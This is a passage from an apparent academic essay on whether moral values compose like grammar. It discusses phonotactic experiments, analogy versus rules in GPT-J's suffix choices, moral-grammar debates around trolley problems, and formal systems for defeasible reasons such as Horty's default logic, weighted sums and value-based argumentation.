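For the 33 students in the analysis, breaking the vowel rule reduced the odds of accepting a word to about 44 percent of the odds for a correct word, and breaking the consonant rule reduced them to about 17 percent. Breaking both reduced them to about 8 percent, close to the product of the other two figures. A weighted sum would predict this, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. When students rated the words from 0 to 100, breaking the vowel rule lowered the rating by about 7 points, breaking the consonant rule by about 24, and breaking both by about 33.

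These numbers fit addition well, but the key comparison for strict ranking is between "mite" and "mito". If the consonant rule outranked the vowel rule, "mito" should have been no worse than "mite". It scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant in either task. A second experiment, which used a different consonant rule, gives better evidence. That rule turned out to be about as strong as the vowel rule, and the 34 students judged words that broke both rules significantly worse than words that broke either one alone. In another experiment, with longer words, breaking the same rule twice was worse than breaking it once.

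Nothing in the training words showed how two violations should combine, so the students must already have had some way of combining them. That method may not always be simple addition. Breiss and Albright (2022), in *Cumulative markedness effects*, varied how many exceptions an invented language had. Where the restrictions were weakest, people judged double violations to be worse than the sum of the separate ones, even though nothing in the language they had learned showed this. Cabrera (2025), in *One-shot vs. competitions phonotactics in modeling constraint cumulativity*, finds that in probabilistic models, the choice of competing candidates determines whether a further violation can lower a word's probability by more than the previous one did.

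The experiments also test only part of weighing, because both violations count against the word and the students never had to balance opposing considerations.

### How context fixes meaning

Premise 1 also includes the claim that parts make constant contributions. The standard principle of compositionality requires only that the meaning of a complex expression depend on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together, which is compatible with a good deal of context-sensitivity.

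The word "I" always refers to whoever is speaking, so who "I am hungry" is about depends on who says it. The philosopher David Kaplan called this constant rule the word's *character*, and called what the word contributes on a particular occasion its *content*. Because the character stays the same when the content changes, a learner who knows the rule can understand "I" from a speaker she has never met.

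The word "good" is a harder case. A good knife cuts well, but a good parent does something different, and a good thief who is a parent may not be a good parent. "Good" therefore can't contribute one property that all good things share. One could say that, like "thrice", it always performs the same operation, which is to apply the standard that goes with the noun.

But SCAN supplies the action that "thrice" repeats, while the dictionary meaning of "parent" does not fully supply the standard for being a good one. Someone who understands "good knife" and knows that a parent is a person with a child still has to learn what parents ought to do. Even the two words in "good knife" don't determine what makes a knife good, since a chef's good knife would be a bad one for an actor pretending to stab someone on stage.

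So the principle of compositionality can still hold if context helps determine what each part contributes. Its usefulness to a learner then depends on whether context has regular effects. A single short rule covers every use of "I", but to interpret "good" a learner needs to know about knives, parents and the purposes of the people talking about them. The situation is similar for moral principles that mention context.

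### Rules or resemblance in a language model

Even where a language is regular, a model may not have learned its rules and could instead judge a new word by its resemblance to words it has seen. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) point out that the two methods give the same answers wherever the pattern is regular, so they studied a less regular part of English, the choice between "-ity" and "-ness" when an adjective becomes a noun. Adjectives in "-able" strongly tend to take "-ity" ("availability") and those in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"), but those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary.

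Their main subject was GPT-J, an older language model whose training text is public. They fitted two much simpler models to the relevant words in that text. One infers rules and assigns each a reliability, and the other stores examples and chooses the ending that the most similar examples support. They then invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and compared the simple models' choices with GPT-J's. These are the percentages of choices that matched, for the versions of the simple models that count every occurrence of a word:

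| Adjective ending | Rule model | Analogy model |
|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 66.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 61.3 | 70.3 |

The rule model and the analogy model form different nouns from the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule model predicts "pepulativity", because its rule is that adjectives ending in "-tive" take "-ity". The analogy model predicts "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J. The analogy model's prediction is based on similar words, including "manipulativeness", which occurs 1,544 times in the training text, compared with 26 for "manipulativity".

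The analogy model clearly matches GPT-J better than the rule model does for "-ous", but for "-ive" the difference in the table is not statistically significant. With only two possible endings, random guessing would match GPT-J about half the time, so neither simple model describes it very closely on the variable adjectives.

A second test concerned the regular endings. In a preprint of their study, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) consider an elsewhere rule that adds "-ness" unless the speaker has memorized a form in "-ity". If GPT-J used such a rule, it should be equally confident about common and rare "-ness" words. It was more confident about the common words for every ending they tested, and Hofmann and colleagues conclude that it handles none of these endings by rule. This conclusion assumes that a speaker who has a rule does not also store its results. A model that had learned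 the rule and also memorized common words could show the same frequency effect.

When 22 native English speakers chose endings for the invented adjectives, GPT-4 matched their majority choice for 44 percent of the "-ive" words and 40 percent of the "-ous" words, while the older GPT-J matched it for 63 and 50 percent. The analogy model that counts each different word once, however often it occurs, matched people best. Hofmann and colleagues think people generalize from the number of different words that follow a pattern, while both language models are influenced by how often individual words occur. Both language models are now old, so the result may not hold for current systems.

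Any model that gets every regular case right may have learned the rule, or it may have seen enough similar examples. Only irregular cases or cases far from the training examples can show which. SCAN and COGS have no irregular cases by design, so they can only test this with cases far from the training examples.

Premise 1 is therefore true of those benchmarks and of arithmetic, but only partly true of natural language. The general rules of natural language have exceptions, its constraints can lose to stronger ones or to several weaker ones together, and context helps determine what some words contribute to a sentence's meaning. Natural language still seems more constant than values, because a constraint such as "keep the voicing" always counts in the same direction and a word such as "I" follows one short rule. The objection actually contrasts values with the artificial tasks that researchers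 built, and anyone who proposes that moral judgement has a grammar needs to specify which of these pictures of grammar they mean.

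## The proposal that moral judgement has a grammar

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls compared our sense of justice to a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. A linguist tries to find principles that sort sentences as the speaker does, and these go far beyond anything the speaker could state. Rawls expected that the principles behind our moral judgements would also go far beyond what we could state.

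In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman illustrate this kind of unstated knowledge with the contraction of "is". English speakers can shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but they don't shorten "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Nobody teaches children this rule, and few adults could state it.

The argument for a moral grammar starts from the fact that people can judge acts they have never come across. The number of such possible acts is unlimited, so people can't have memorized a verdict for each. Hauser and colleagues infer that people use principles with slots for the agent, the intention, the action, the recipient and the harm. A crude example is the principle that an act is impermissible if the agent intends an action that harms someone. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) also argues that children's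 moral experience is too limited to explain what they come to know, so part of the grammar must be innate. Whether any of it is innate is a separate question from whether people have a moral grammar, because they could also learn one.

Hauser and colleagues compare "John kisses Mary" and "Mary kisses John" with a mother who gratuitously hits her three-year-old son and a son who gratuitously hits his mother. Each pair has the same parts in a different arrangement, and most people would condemn only the mother. But Hauser and colleagues say we imagine a malicious mother and a frustrated boy with little self-control, so the judgement depends on what we know about three-year-olds as well as on the arrangement.

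### How a moral grammar would judge a trolley case

Much of the evidence comes from trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone does something that kills one. Hauser and colleagues put four versions on a website. About 5,000 people, mostly from English-speaking countries, answered, and the researchers analysed only each person's first answer.

| Agent | How the one person dies | Judged permissible |
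|---|---|---|
| Denise | She turns the trolley onto a side track where the person is standing | 89% |
| Frank | He pushes a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley | 11% |
| Ned | He turns the trolley onto a loop of track, where a man's body slows it | 55% |
| Oscar | He turns the trolley onto a loop of track, where a heavy object slows it, but a man is standing in front of the object | 72% |

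Mikhail's model adds structure to a story in five steps. Applied to Ned, they are roughly these:

1. Put the events in order. Ned throws the switch, the trolley turns and hits the man, it slows down, and the five escape.
2. Identify the causes. Throwing the switch makes the trolley hit the man, and hitting him slows it enough for the five to escape.
3. Mark the effects as good or bad. The man's death is bad, and the survival of the five is good.
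4. Identify the intentions. Ned's goal is to save the five, and his plan works only if the trolley hits the man, so hitting him is a means to that goal.
5. Apply the moral rules to this description.

Mikhail explains trolley judgements with two rules from law and moral philosophy. One prohibits intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact without consent. The other is the principle of double effect, which can justify an otherwise prohibited act if the good it does outweighs the harm and the harm is not intended. Ned's act is impermissible because he uses the collision with the man as a means, so double effect does not justify it. Oscar's plan would work just as well if the man weren't there, so the man's death is a side effect. Oscar's act is permissible because the five lives saved also outweigh the one lost.

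Steps 1 to 4 describe what Ned did, and step 5 gives the verdict. The proposal therefore combines two claims, that the input to moral judgement has compositional structure and that the verdict follows from this structure by strict rules. Someone can accept the first and reject the second.

### Agreement about the input

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, who rejects the analogy with language, agrees that people have to categorize an act before they can judge it, and that this requires a way of combining representations. He denies that this ability is specifically moral, since psychopaths have difficulty with moral rules but can recognize that one person is intentionally hurting another. Hauser, Young and Cushman, in *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, reply that they never thought it was specifically moral. By "moral faculty" they mean whatever combines these general-purpose representations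 into a verdict.

Ron Mallon, another philosopher, sees no evidence for a single faculty of that kind. He cites Shaun Nichols's suggestion that one mental system might compare good and bad outcomes while another reacts against intended harm. Together they could produce the verdicts that double effect predicts, even if nobody's mind contained that principle. Hauser and colleagues accept that a principle can fit people's judgements without being in their heads, and say that finding one that fits is only the first stage. This dispute matters little to whether values compose, because several systems together can compute a compositional function as well as one can.

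It is less certain that people's descriptions of an act have the structure the theory gives them. If people think of the man's death as Ned's means, they should accept a sentence such as "Ned killed the man in order to save the five". Psychologists tested this by giving participants double-effect dilemmas and asking about descriptions with "by" and "in order to". The answers did not relate to moral judgements as the theory predicts. Either people do not represent these acts as the theory claims, or such phrases are a poor test of whether they do. The experimenters concluded that the procedures need revising, though they still thought the analogy with language was theoretically rich.

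Even so, a model that reads about Ned has to work out who did what to whom, which is close to what COGS tests. Results on syntax may therefore be relevant to the input to moral judgement, even if moral verdicts follow no strict rule.

### Does the verdict follow by rule?

The distinction between means and side effects correctly predicts that people will judge Oscar more favourably than Ned. But Frank and Ned both use a man's body as a means, and five times as many people approve of what Ned does as approve of what Frank does, a gap of 44 percentage points. The gap between Ned and Oscar is 17 points, which requires only about one person in six to judge them differently.

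A defender of moral grammar can add more principles. In their reply, Hauser and colleagues report a study of about 300 people that tested three. Each compares a harm with an equivalent harm:

- Harm by action is worse than harm by omission.
- Harm intended as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect.
- Harm that involves physical contact with the victim is worse than harm that does not.

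The judgements supported these principles in 17 of 18 pairs of cases. When people justified their answers, 80 percent identified the difference between action and omission and 60 percent the difference in contact, but only 30 percent identified the difference between intended and foreseen harm. So people are more aware of some of the principles they use than of others.

The contact principle helps explain why people judge Frank more harshly than Ned, but it does not determine whether either act is permissible. That also depends on how much worse contact makes an act and how much saving five lives counts in its favour. These principles are therefore more like Ross's *prima facie* duties, or the weighted constraints of Harmonic Grammar, than like the rules of SCAN. Double effect also involves weighing, because the good has to outweigh the harm, and Mikhail's fuller model includes a calculation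 of risk with five variables. The grammar as a whole could still give exactly one verdict for each description. But all four trolley cases set five lives against one, so they provide little evidence about the weights.

Prinz explains the same four results without a moral grammar. He thinks people learn a strong rule against intentional killing and a weaker one in favour of helping, and that each rule gets its strength from emotion. The rule against killing has more force when an act is vivid and resembles a typical killing. Frank's shove is violent and typical, while Denise only pulls a lever. Ned has to intend that the trolley crush the man, and Oscar doesn't. Prinz also notes that Oscar's story introduces the victim in a 20-word sentence and Denise's in a 10-word one, which might make Oscar's victim more noticeable.

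Prinz calls these explanations sketchy, and without a way to measure resemblance or vividness, they could probably fit other results too. But his theory also predicts that emotion affects the verdict, and Hauser and colleagues report evidence for this from six patients with damage to a part of the brain that links emotion to decisions. These patients were more likely than other people to approve of acts such as throwing a man off a bridge to save five others, though they judged less personal dilemmas normally. The sample is small, but the result counts against the strong version of the moral grammar proposal, on which the verdict comes before any emotion. Hauser and colleagues now suggest that emotion may help shape the input.

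Moral variation between cultures is another difficulty. Some linguists think that all languages share a set of principles and differ in a few settings, called parameters. Prinz objects that a few settings cannot explain how widely cultures differ about whom one may harm, and *Moral Nativism* (2017) also finds little evidence for parameters in moral judgement. Jackendoff (2009), in *The Natural Logic of Morals and of Laws*, gives an example that looks more like a parameter: a moral code may require, permit or forbid retaliation for a harm. But he thinks trolley problems are too narrow a basis for a theory of morality, since they mostly test the principle "Don't hurt people". Even that principle depends on group membership, because people commonly regard killing an enemy in war as good.

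### Whether judgements respond to reasons

The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected to Rawls that whatever native speakers agree on is English, but what ordinary people agree is wrong may not be wrong. He added that a plausible ethical theory can change our moral intuitions, but a linguistic theory can't change our intuitions about grammar.

Defenders can answer the point about agreement by saying that a moral grammar describes how people judge, without implying that they judge correctly. Hauser and colleagues largely concede the point about changing intuitions. Linguists who know the principles of grammar speak like everyone else, but people who learn about double effect might well start to judge differently. For example, the American Medical Association's policy allowed doctors to withdraw life support but not to give a dying patient a fatal overdose, and many doctors found the distinction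 meaningless. Hauser and colleagues think the comparison with language would still be a useful source of questions even if morality turned out to work differently.

Reasons can change a verdict by changing either the description of the act or the rule applied to it. If we learn that the man on Ned's track had agreed to be hit, the description changes, and a strict rule can give a new verdict, provided that the description has a slot for consent. A holist would doubt that any short list of slots is enough. If someone persuades us that it doesn't matter whether a death is a means or a side effect, the rule changes but the description stays the same. A grammar that allows this describes how a person judges at one time, and it may not describe how she will judge after reflection.

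A related objection is that moral judgements come in degrees, since murder is much worse than stealing paper clips. This is a weaker reason to reject the analogy, because judgements about language also come in degrees, as the California students' ratings of invented words did.

### Categories instead of rules

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, reject the claim that moral verdicts follow rules. They compare the category "morally wrong" to "things to pack into a suitcase", a category that frequent travellers form easily through practice. Someone who has often classed hitting and kicking people as wrong may come to class "causing harm to people" as wrong too. McHugh and colleagues say these rule-like generalizations "are not true rules", because people classify each new case afresh and the context can affect the result. This account resembles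 the analogy model of how GPT-J chooses between the suffixes "-ity" and "-ness".

Their theory offers another explanation of why people can't justify some of their judgements. Hauser and colleagues found that only 13 percent of people who judged Ned and Oscar differently could point to any relevant factual difference between the two stories, and took this as a sign of hidden principles. But McHugh and colleagues point out that people also find it hard to explain why they class an imagined creature as a cat. In their view, people struggle to explain what is wrong with taboo acts because they have often called such acts wrong but rarely discussed why. This explanation works less well for Ned's case, since hardly anyone has had practice in judging cases like it.

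McHugh and colleagues also discuss someone who learns that a close friend has been stealing from work. Studies suggest that people judge those close to them more leniently than strangers. A strict rule could allow for this if the description of the act included the friendship. But McHugh and colleagues predict that people who excuse a friend's theft will gradually become more lenient about theft in general, even if they aren't trying to be consistent. If this is right, making a judgement can change the standard a person applies to the next one, whereas carrying out "jump thrice" does not change what "thrice" means.

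## Formal systems that combine defeasible considerations

One answer to the objection is that values do compose, but under a different formalism than the one that suits SCAN. Logicians and statisticians have built several kinds of formalism for considerations that can outweigh or cancel one another, and three of these can handle at least part of the promise example. The three differ in what they use to compute a verdict on an unseen case and what data a learner would need to fill in their details.

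### Ranked defaults

Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, treats reasons as *defaults*, which are rules of inference that other rules can defeat. "Birds fly" becomes "if it is a bird, conclude that it flies". A stronger default about penguins, with the opposite conclusion, defeats it when the bird is a penguin. The promise example needs four defaults:

- D1: if she promised to go, conclude that she should go.
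- D2: if a stranger needs urgent help, conclude that she should not go.
- D3: if she promised under threat, conclude that D1 is out.
- D4: if a doctor is treating the stranger and wants people to keep clear, conclude that D2 is out.

D2 ranks above D1. "Out" is Horty's marker for a default that no longer applies.

To find the verdict, one looks for the right *scenario*, meaning the set of defaults to rely on. Given a scenario, a default is *excluded* if the facts and the scenario's conclusions imply that it is out. It is *triggered* if they imply its premise and do not exclude it. It is *conflicted* if they imply the opposite of its conclusion, and *defeated* if a stronger triggered default contradicts it. A default is *binding* if it is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated. The right scenario S contains exactly its own binding defaults:

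S = Binding(S).

Horty adds a restriction against rules that support only themselves, such as "if A, conclude A".

Suppose the facts are the promise and the stranger's need. If she relies on neither D1 nor D2, D2 is binding but missing from the scenario. If she relies on D1 alone, D2 defeats it. If she relies on both, their conclusions contradict each other, so neither is binding. Only the scenario containing D2 alone works, so she should stop. But D1 is still triggered, and Horty identifies reasons with the premises of triggered defaults. Her promise therefore remains a reason, even though the stranger's need outweighs it.

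If the facts are the promise and the threat, D3 excludes D1. The right scenario then contains only D3, which has no conclusion about whether to go. This is correct because the threat isn't in itself a reason to stay away. If the facts are the promise, the stranger and the doctor, D4 excludes D2, and D1 is binding again. A fifth default could exclude D4 when the doctor asks for help. In Horty's own example of this, one drug makes everything look red and a second drug is its antidote.

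An unseen case might combine a coerced promise with an injured stranger. No default mentions this combination, but the facts, the defaults and their ranking still determine a verdict. D3 excludes D1, which leaves D2, so she should stop. Her promise isn't a reason here, which fits the view that she owes nobody an apology.

Learning the ranking requires cases in which two reasons conflict. Ten defaults form 45 pairs, but a learner who knows that A outranks B and B outranks C can infer that A outranks C without seeing those two conflict. Exclusion could take more data to learn, because if each of ten considerations might exclude the default of any of the other nine, there are 90 possible exclusion rules.

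However, one exclusion rule can cover many defaults. In an example Horty takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school, and has promised to consider only his son's interests. A single rule excludes every default that does not concern those interests. The rule also applies to new considerations, as long as Colin can tell whether they concern his son's interests.

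When the ranking is incomplete, there may be no single verdict. If D1 and D2 were unranked, a scenario with only D1 would work, and so would one with only D2. Horty lists three responses. She could pick either scenario, accept both that she ought to go and that she ought not to, or accept only what follows in both scenarios, which would leave her with no conclusion about going. A default can also have a ranking as its conclusion, such as "if he has only sprained his ankle, D1 outranks D2". *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the resulting priorities as context-dependent.

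In a system of ranked defaults, lower-ranked defaults do not combine to outweigh a higher-ranked one. In Nair's bridge case, the toll defeats the film and the restaurant separately, so the verdict is to stay. Adding a default with the premise "there is a good film and a good restaurant" and ranking it above the toll would change the verdict, but this default is a new rule for the combination, like the extra constraint Nishimura added for "doggu".

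### Weighted sums

A weighted sum handles the bridge easily but has trouble with the threat. Suppose that each letter in this formula is 1 if the fact is present and 0 if it is absent:

score = 15P − 40N + 5L − 15T

P is the promise, N the stranger's need, L her liking for the café, and T the threat someone used to try to get a promise from her. She should go if the score is positive and should not go if it is negative. A score of zero does not settle the question. The threat has a weight of −15 so that it cancels the promise.

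But if she refuses to promise, the threat still has a weight of −15, and outweighs her liking for the café. The plain sum therefore tells her to stay away, although there is no promise to cancel. (This leaves aside any danger from the man who threatened her.) An *interaction term* solves the problem:

score = 15P − 40N + 5L − 15PT = 15P(1 − T) − 40N + 5L

The product PT is 1 only when she both promised and faced a threat. In the second version of the formula, the threat multiplies the promise's weight by zero.

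| Facts | Plain sum | With interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | 15 | 15 |
| Promise, stranger | −25 | −25 |
| Promise, threat | 0 | 0 |
| Promise, threat, stranger | −40 | −40 |
| Promise, threat, likes the café | 5 | 5 |
| Threat, likes the café, no promise | −10 | 5 |

Only the last row distinguishes the two models. If every threat in the training data had secured a promise, both models would fit the data equally well.

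Some cases need interaction terms for more than two facts. For example, the violent man's promise to a court seemed to count even though the court had threatened him with prison. A term for "promise and court" could restore the promise's weight, but it would also give too much weight to promises that people freely make to a court. A term for "threat and court" would produce a reason to do what the court wants even if the man had promised nothing. The model needs a term for promise, threat and court together. Horty's logic would need only one more default, which excludes D3 if a court made the threat justly.

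These are the counts for ten yes-or-no considerations, which can form 1,024 combinations:

| Model | Numbers to learn | Combinations left to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 11 | 1,013 |
| Sum with every pairwise interaction | 56 | 968 |
| Separate value for every combination | 1,024 | 0 |

Adding a weight for each of the 45 pairs raises the total from 11 to 56, and adding one for every group of three would raise it to 176. The last column assumes ideal data, in which each case comes with an exact score. The learner could then fit the plain sum from one case with no considerations and ten cases with one each. To fit the pairwise model, it would also need the 45 cases with exactly two considerations.

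Training data often contain verdicts instead of scores, and a verdict only narrows the range of possible weights. If the woman should stop, the stranger's need outweighs one promise, but it might not outweigh two. To predict the verdict when there are two promises, the learner needs evidence about how much the need outweighs one.

### Is exclusion just a weight of zero?

The interaction term multiplies the promise's weight by zero, so it may look equivalent to exclusion. Horty cites several philosophers who hold roughly this view, including Dancy and Schroeder. He once developed a version himself, in which exclusion lowers a default's priority below a threshold. But any weaker default would then fall below the threshold too. Horty gives two examples with the same structure, and this consequence seems right in only one of them.

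In the first example, a mathematician says he has proved a conjecture, and a more reliable one says she has proved it false. A third says that the second is too unreliable to trust. It would then be odd to trust the first mathematician, who is even less reliable. In the second example, a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. The soldier should obey the captain, although the captain has the lowest rank of the three officers.

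The formula with the interaction term fits the officers, because setting one weight to zero leaves the others unchanged. To fit the mathematicians, it needs another term that also cancels the first mathematician's weight. Horty's logic fits the officers without changes, and to fit the mathematicians he adds a general rule that when a default is excluded, every weaker default is excluded too. Both formalisms can therefore give the same results for these examples, but Horty's rule would also cover a fourth mathematician, while the weighted sum would need a new term for him.

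### Arguments that promote values

The third kind of formalism, which Trevor Bench-Capon introduced in 2003, starts from arguments that attack one another. Each argument promotes a value, and an *audience* ranks the values. An attack fails only if the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above the value of the attacker. The promise example needs these arguments:

- "Go, because you promised" promotes keeping faith.
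- "Stop, because he needs help" promotes care.
- "The promise doesn't bind you, because he forced it out of you" promotes freedom.

The first two arguments attack each other, and the third attacks the first. To reach a verdict, one can accept every argument that nothing defeats, discard the arguments that the accepted ones defeat, and repeat. If the audience ranks care above keeping faith, "stop" defeats "go". In the case with the threat, the third argument defeats "go" unless the audience ranks keeping faith above freedom. Horty's logic has no such condition, because in it a weaker default can exclude a stronger one.

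The doctor adds an argument for keeping clear, which attacks "stop". Both arguments promote care, so the attack succeeds however the audience ranks the values, and "go" is accepted again.

The formalism computes the verdict on an unseen case from the attacks between arguments, the value each argument promotes, and the audience's ranking of those values. Once a learner has seen how an audience resolves one conflict between care and keeping faith, it can predict the outcome of every other conflict between arguments that promote those two values. But the prediction is the same for a promise to have coffee and a promise to deliver medicine, unless the ranking can change with the context.

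In *From Contexts to Values*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) study arguments whose attacks succeed in some contexts and fail in others. In their example, a safety argument may defeat a cost argument during an incident but not during routine planning. They ask whether one assignment of values to arguments, with a separate ranking of those values for each context, can reproduce which attacks succeed in which contexts. Sometimes it cannot, even when value rankings can represent each context on its own.

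Suppose "go" and "stop" defeat each other when the stranger has a sprained ankle, but only the attack by "stop" succeeds when he is bleeding badly. For the arguments to defeat each other, they must promote the same value, because a ranking must put one of any two different values above the other. For only one attack to succeed, they must promote different values, so no single assignment of values to the arguments fits both contexts.

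Sadowski and Chudziak's own example is less obvious. Argument x attacks y, y attacks z, and z attacks x. In one context all three attacks succeed. No argument's value can then rank above that of its attacker, and going round the circle, this is possible only if all three promote the same value. In the other context the attack of x on y fails, so y's value must rank above x's. (Their version includes a fourth argument, which makes no difference to this point.)

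Both examples depend on the rule against ties between different values. If ties were allowed, one could give every argument its own value and choose a new ranking for each context. Any contexts that value rankings can represent separately could then be represented together. But no value would cover two arguments, so learning about one promise would not help a learner with the next.

Sadowski and Chudziak also measured how often one assignment works in small, randomly generated examples. With three arguments, it worked in 54.9 percent of examples with one context, 10.5 percent with two, 1.51 percent with three and 0.18 percent with four. With five arguments and two contexts, it worked in about 0.003 percent. Some decline is expected because value rankings must represent each added context separately. The random examples also make every pattern of successful and failed attacks equally likely.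 Sadowski and Chudziak say that this is not a model of real applications. Moral judgements are probably more regular, so the percentages do not show how often this formalism would fail on them.

Their program ran the check on 1,000 arguments, 100,000 attacks and 20 contexts in five seconds. Researchers could quickly find out whether one assignment of values fits a record of which considerations defeated which in a model's choices, but getting a reliable record would be harder.

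### When "compositional" rules nothing out

One can extend each of these formalisms when it meets an awkward case, which creates a problem for the claim that values compose. Zadrozny (1994), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that any assignment of meanings to expressions can be encoded in a compositional way. Suppose that m gives the original meaning of each expression. His theorem says that there is a new assignment μ such that, for all expressions s and t,

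μ(s·t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

The new meaning of s is a function that maps the new meaning of t to the new meaning of the whole, and one can recover the original meaning of s from this function. Zadrozny constructs μ by making each new meaning a table that lists the result of combining the expression with every other expression. The table for "high" has one entry for "wall", which gives a high wall, and another for "seas", which gives the open sea, so even idioms are compositional by this standard.

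One could write a similar table for values. The entry for "I promised" would be "go" when the promise is the only consideration, "stop" when there is also an injured stranger, "no reason" when there is also a threat, and so on for every combination. The verdict would then depend only on the contributions of the parts. But, as with Brown's permissive redescriptions, someone would have to know every verdict in advance to write the table.

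Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, objects that constructions like Zadrozny's avoid the real question. To show that a language is not compositional, one finds two expressions that have the same meaning but change the meaning of some larger expression when swapped. Zadrozny's method gives the two expressions different meanings, which removes the problem without explaining it. Westerståhl points out that a much simpler method also works, which is to define the new meaning of every expression as the expression itself paired with its old meaning. No two expressions then have the same meaning, so the language is trivially compositional.

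Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, reply that Westerståhl requires expressions that intuitively mean the same to get the same value, which the usual definition does not. If swapping two expressions ever changes the meaning of a larger expression, no compositional assignment can give them the same value. They also argue that a theory can be systematic without being compositional, for example if the parts determine a set of possible meanings and the context selects one. Horty's logic is similar when two unranked defaults leave two scenarios open.

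We can apply Westerståhl's test to values. Suppose the woman also has a parcel to collect next to the café, and this reason has a weight of 15, the same as her promise. Without a threat, swapping one reason for the other never changes the plain sum's verdict or the right verdict. But if someone has tried to force a promise out of her, the parcel is still a reason to go and the coerced promise is not. So a consideration must contribute more than its weight. We could give each consideration a list of what cancels it, then a list of what cancels those cancellations, but with enough additions the result is Zadrozny's table.

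Zadrozny's own remedy restricts the functions that may combine the parts. Suppose that people read a numeral by splitting off its last digit, so that 347 consists of 34 and 7. If the rule must have the form a × (the earlier part) + b × (the last digit) + c, the numerals 10, 11 and 20 are enough to fix a = 10, b = 1 and c = 0. The rule then gives every other numeral its correct value. If people instead split off the *first* digit, the same three numerals give the rule "ten times the first digit plus the rest", which wrongly predicts 30 + 45 = 75 for 345. Zadrozny proves that no polynomial works for this second way of splitting. Because the restricted claim can fail, its success with the first way of splitting is informative.

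The formalisms for values also make substantive claims only because they rule some things out. In a plain sum, a promise can't lose its weight under threat. Pairwise interactions can't represent the court example. If each default has one premise and the ranking is fixed, the film and the restaurant can't together justify crossing the bridge when neither alone is worth the toll. If value rankings have no ties, two arguments can't be in a standoff in one context and have a clear winner in another.

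Each formalism also has a more flexible version that permits what the stricter one rules out. With a separate default for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten considerations, Horty's logic could reproduce any pattern of verdicts, but it would predict none that the learner had not already seen. Anyone who claims that values need a different compositional formalism therefore has to choose a restricted one before seeing the test cases, fit it to some verdicts, and show that it predicts the others.

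### Agents with explicit reasons

Some researchers build explicit reasons into artificial agents so they don't have to infer a formalism from the agents' choices. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) uses Horty's defaults to derive moral obligations for such an agent. In its version of the logic, background facts can help create a conflict. "Meet your friend" and "help the stranger" do not contradict each other but conflict once the agent knows there isn't time for both. The 2025 work on variable priorities builds the same kind of reasoning into reinforcement learning agents.

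*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) also builds on Horty's logic, using an architecture that combines neural networks with explicit rules. It argues that reasons allow principled decisions without commitment to one correct ethical theory and make transparent justification possible. It credits Ilaria Canavotto and Horty (2022) with a way for such systems to learn from feedback on particular cases. Canavotto presented a hybrid approach to acquiring this kind of knowledge in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023), a talk at the University of Maryland.

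Feedback on one case could also change how the agent decides others. If an agent walked past the stranger to keep an appointment, a person could tell it that the stranger's need was a stronger reason than the promise. The agent could then rank D2 above D1, which would change its verdict in other cases where those defaults conflict. If the person said only "you should have stopped", the agent would not know whether the stranger's need outweighed the promise or something had cancelled the promise.

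Such an agent still has to recognize that someone has made a promise or needs help, so its verdicts in new situations can be wrong even if its defaults and ranking are right. A language model that learned from preference tuning, by contrast, never received a list of defaults to apply from its developers. One of these formalisms might still describe the model's choices, but its ability to represent human values is not evidence that it describes them.

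## What results on strict tasks can show about values

Premise 3 of the objection was that success or failure on one kind of function is evidence about another only if the two share the structure that generalization relies on. SCAN and multiplication differ from value judgements in several ways at once, so their scores alone cannot show which differences matter. Some researchers have built intermediate tasks, where rules have exceptions or conflict with one another.

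### Exceptions in a regular language

PCFG SET is an artificial language of instructions for editing strings of letters. "Echo" repeats the last letter, so "echo A B C" gives A B C C. "Reverse" puts a string in reverse order, so "reverse echo A B C" should give C C B A. For one test in *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) made exceptions to these rules, much as "went" is an exception to the rule that the past tense ends in "-ed". They changed the training data so that four pairs of instructions had a different meaning whenever they occurred together. For example, "reverse echo A B C" gave A B C C.

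The main experiment had one exception for every 1,000 uses of the rarer instruction in the pair. Early in training, the networks often applied the general rule to the exceptions, even though the training data contradicted the rule in those cases. At the peak, a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, did this for 88 percent of the exceptions, and two other kinds of network reached 79 and 68 percent. Children make the same mistake when they say "goed" instead of "went". Hupkes and colleagues take this mistake in a network as evidence that it has learned the rule.

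How much the networks overgeneralized depended on how common the exceptions were. They hardly overgeneralized with one exception per 200 uses, but with one per 10,000, the transformer was still applying the general rule to the exceptions when training ended.

The networks Hupkes and colleagues tested were small and date from 2019, so the percentages are out of date. The exceptions were also arbitrary, since nothing about reversing and echoing explains why combining them should give an unusual result. By contrast, the reason a threat cancels a promise also explains why manipulation does. The test measured how the networks handled exceptions in the training data, so it shows when a network memorizes an exception, but not whether it can recognize a new one.

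### Conflicting rules with stated priorities

In BoardgameQA, a set of reasoning puzzles, the rules conflict and the puzzle states which rule wins. In one puzzle, a frog has $81, a lion has $48 and a dog has $3. The first rule is that if the frog has more money than the other two combined, it builds a power plant near the cat's fields. The second rule, which has priority, is that anything that attacks those fields does not build there. The frog has enough money and there is no sign that it attacks the fields, so it builds. If it had attacked them, the second rule would have overridden the first and it would not build.

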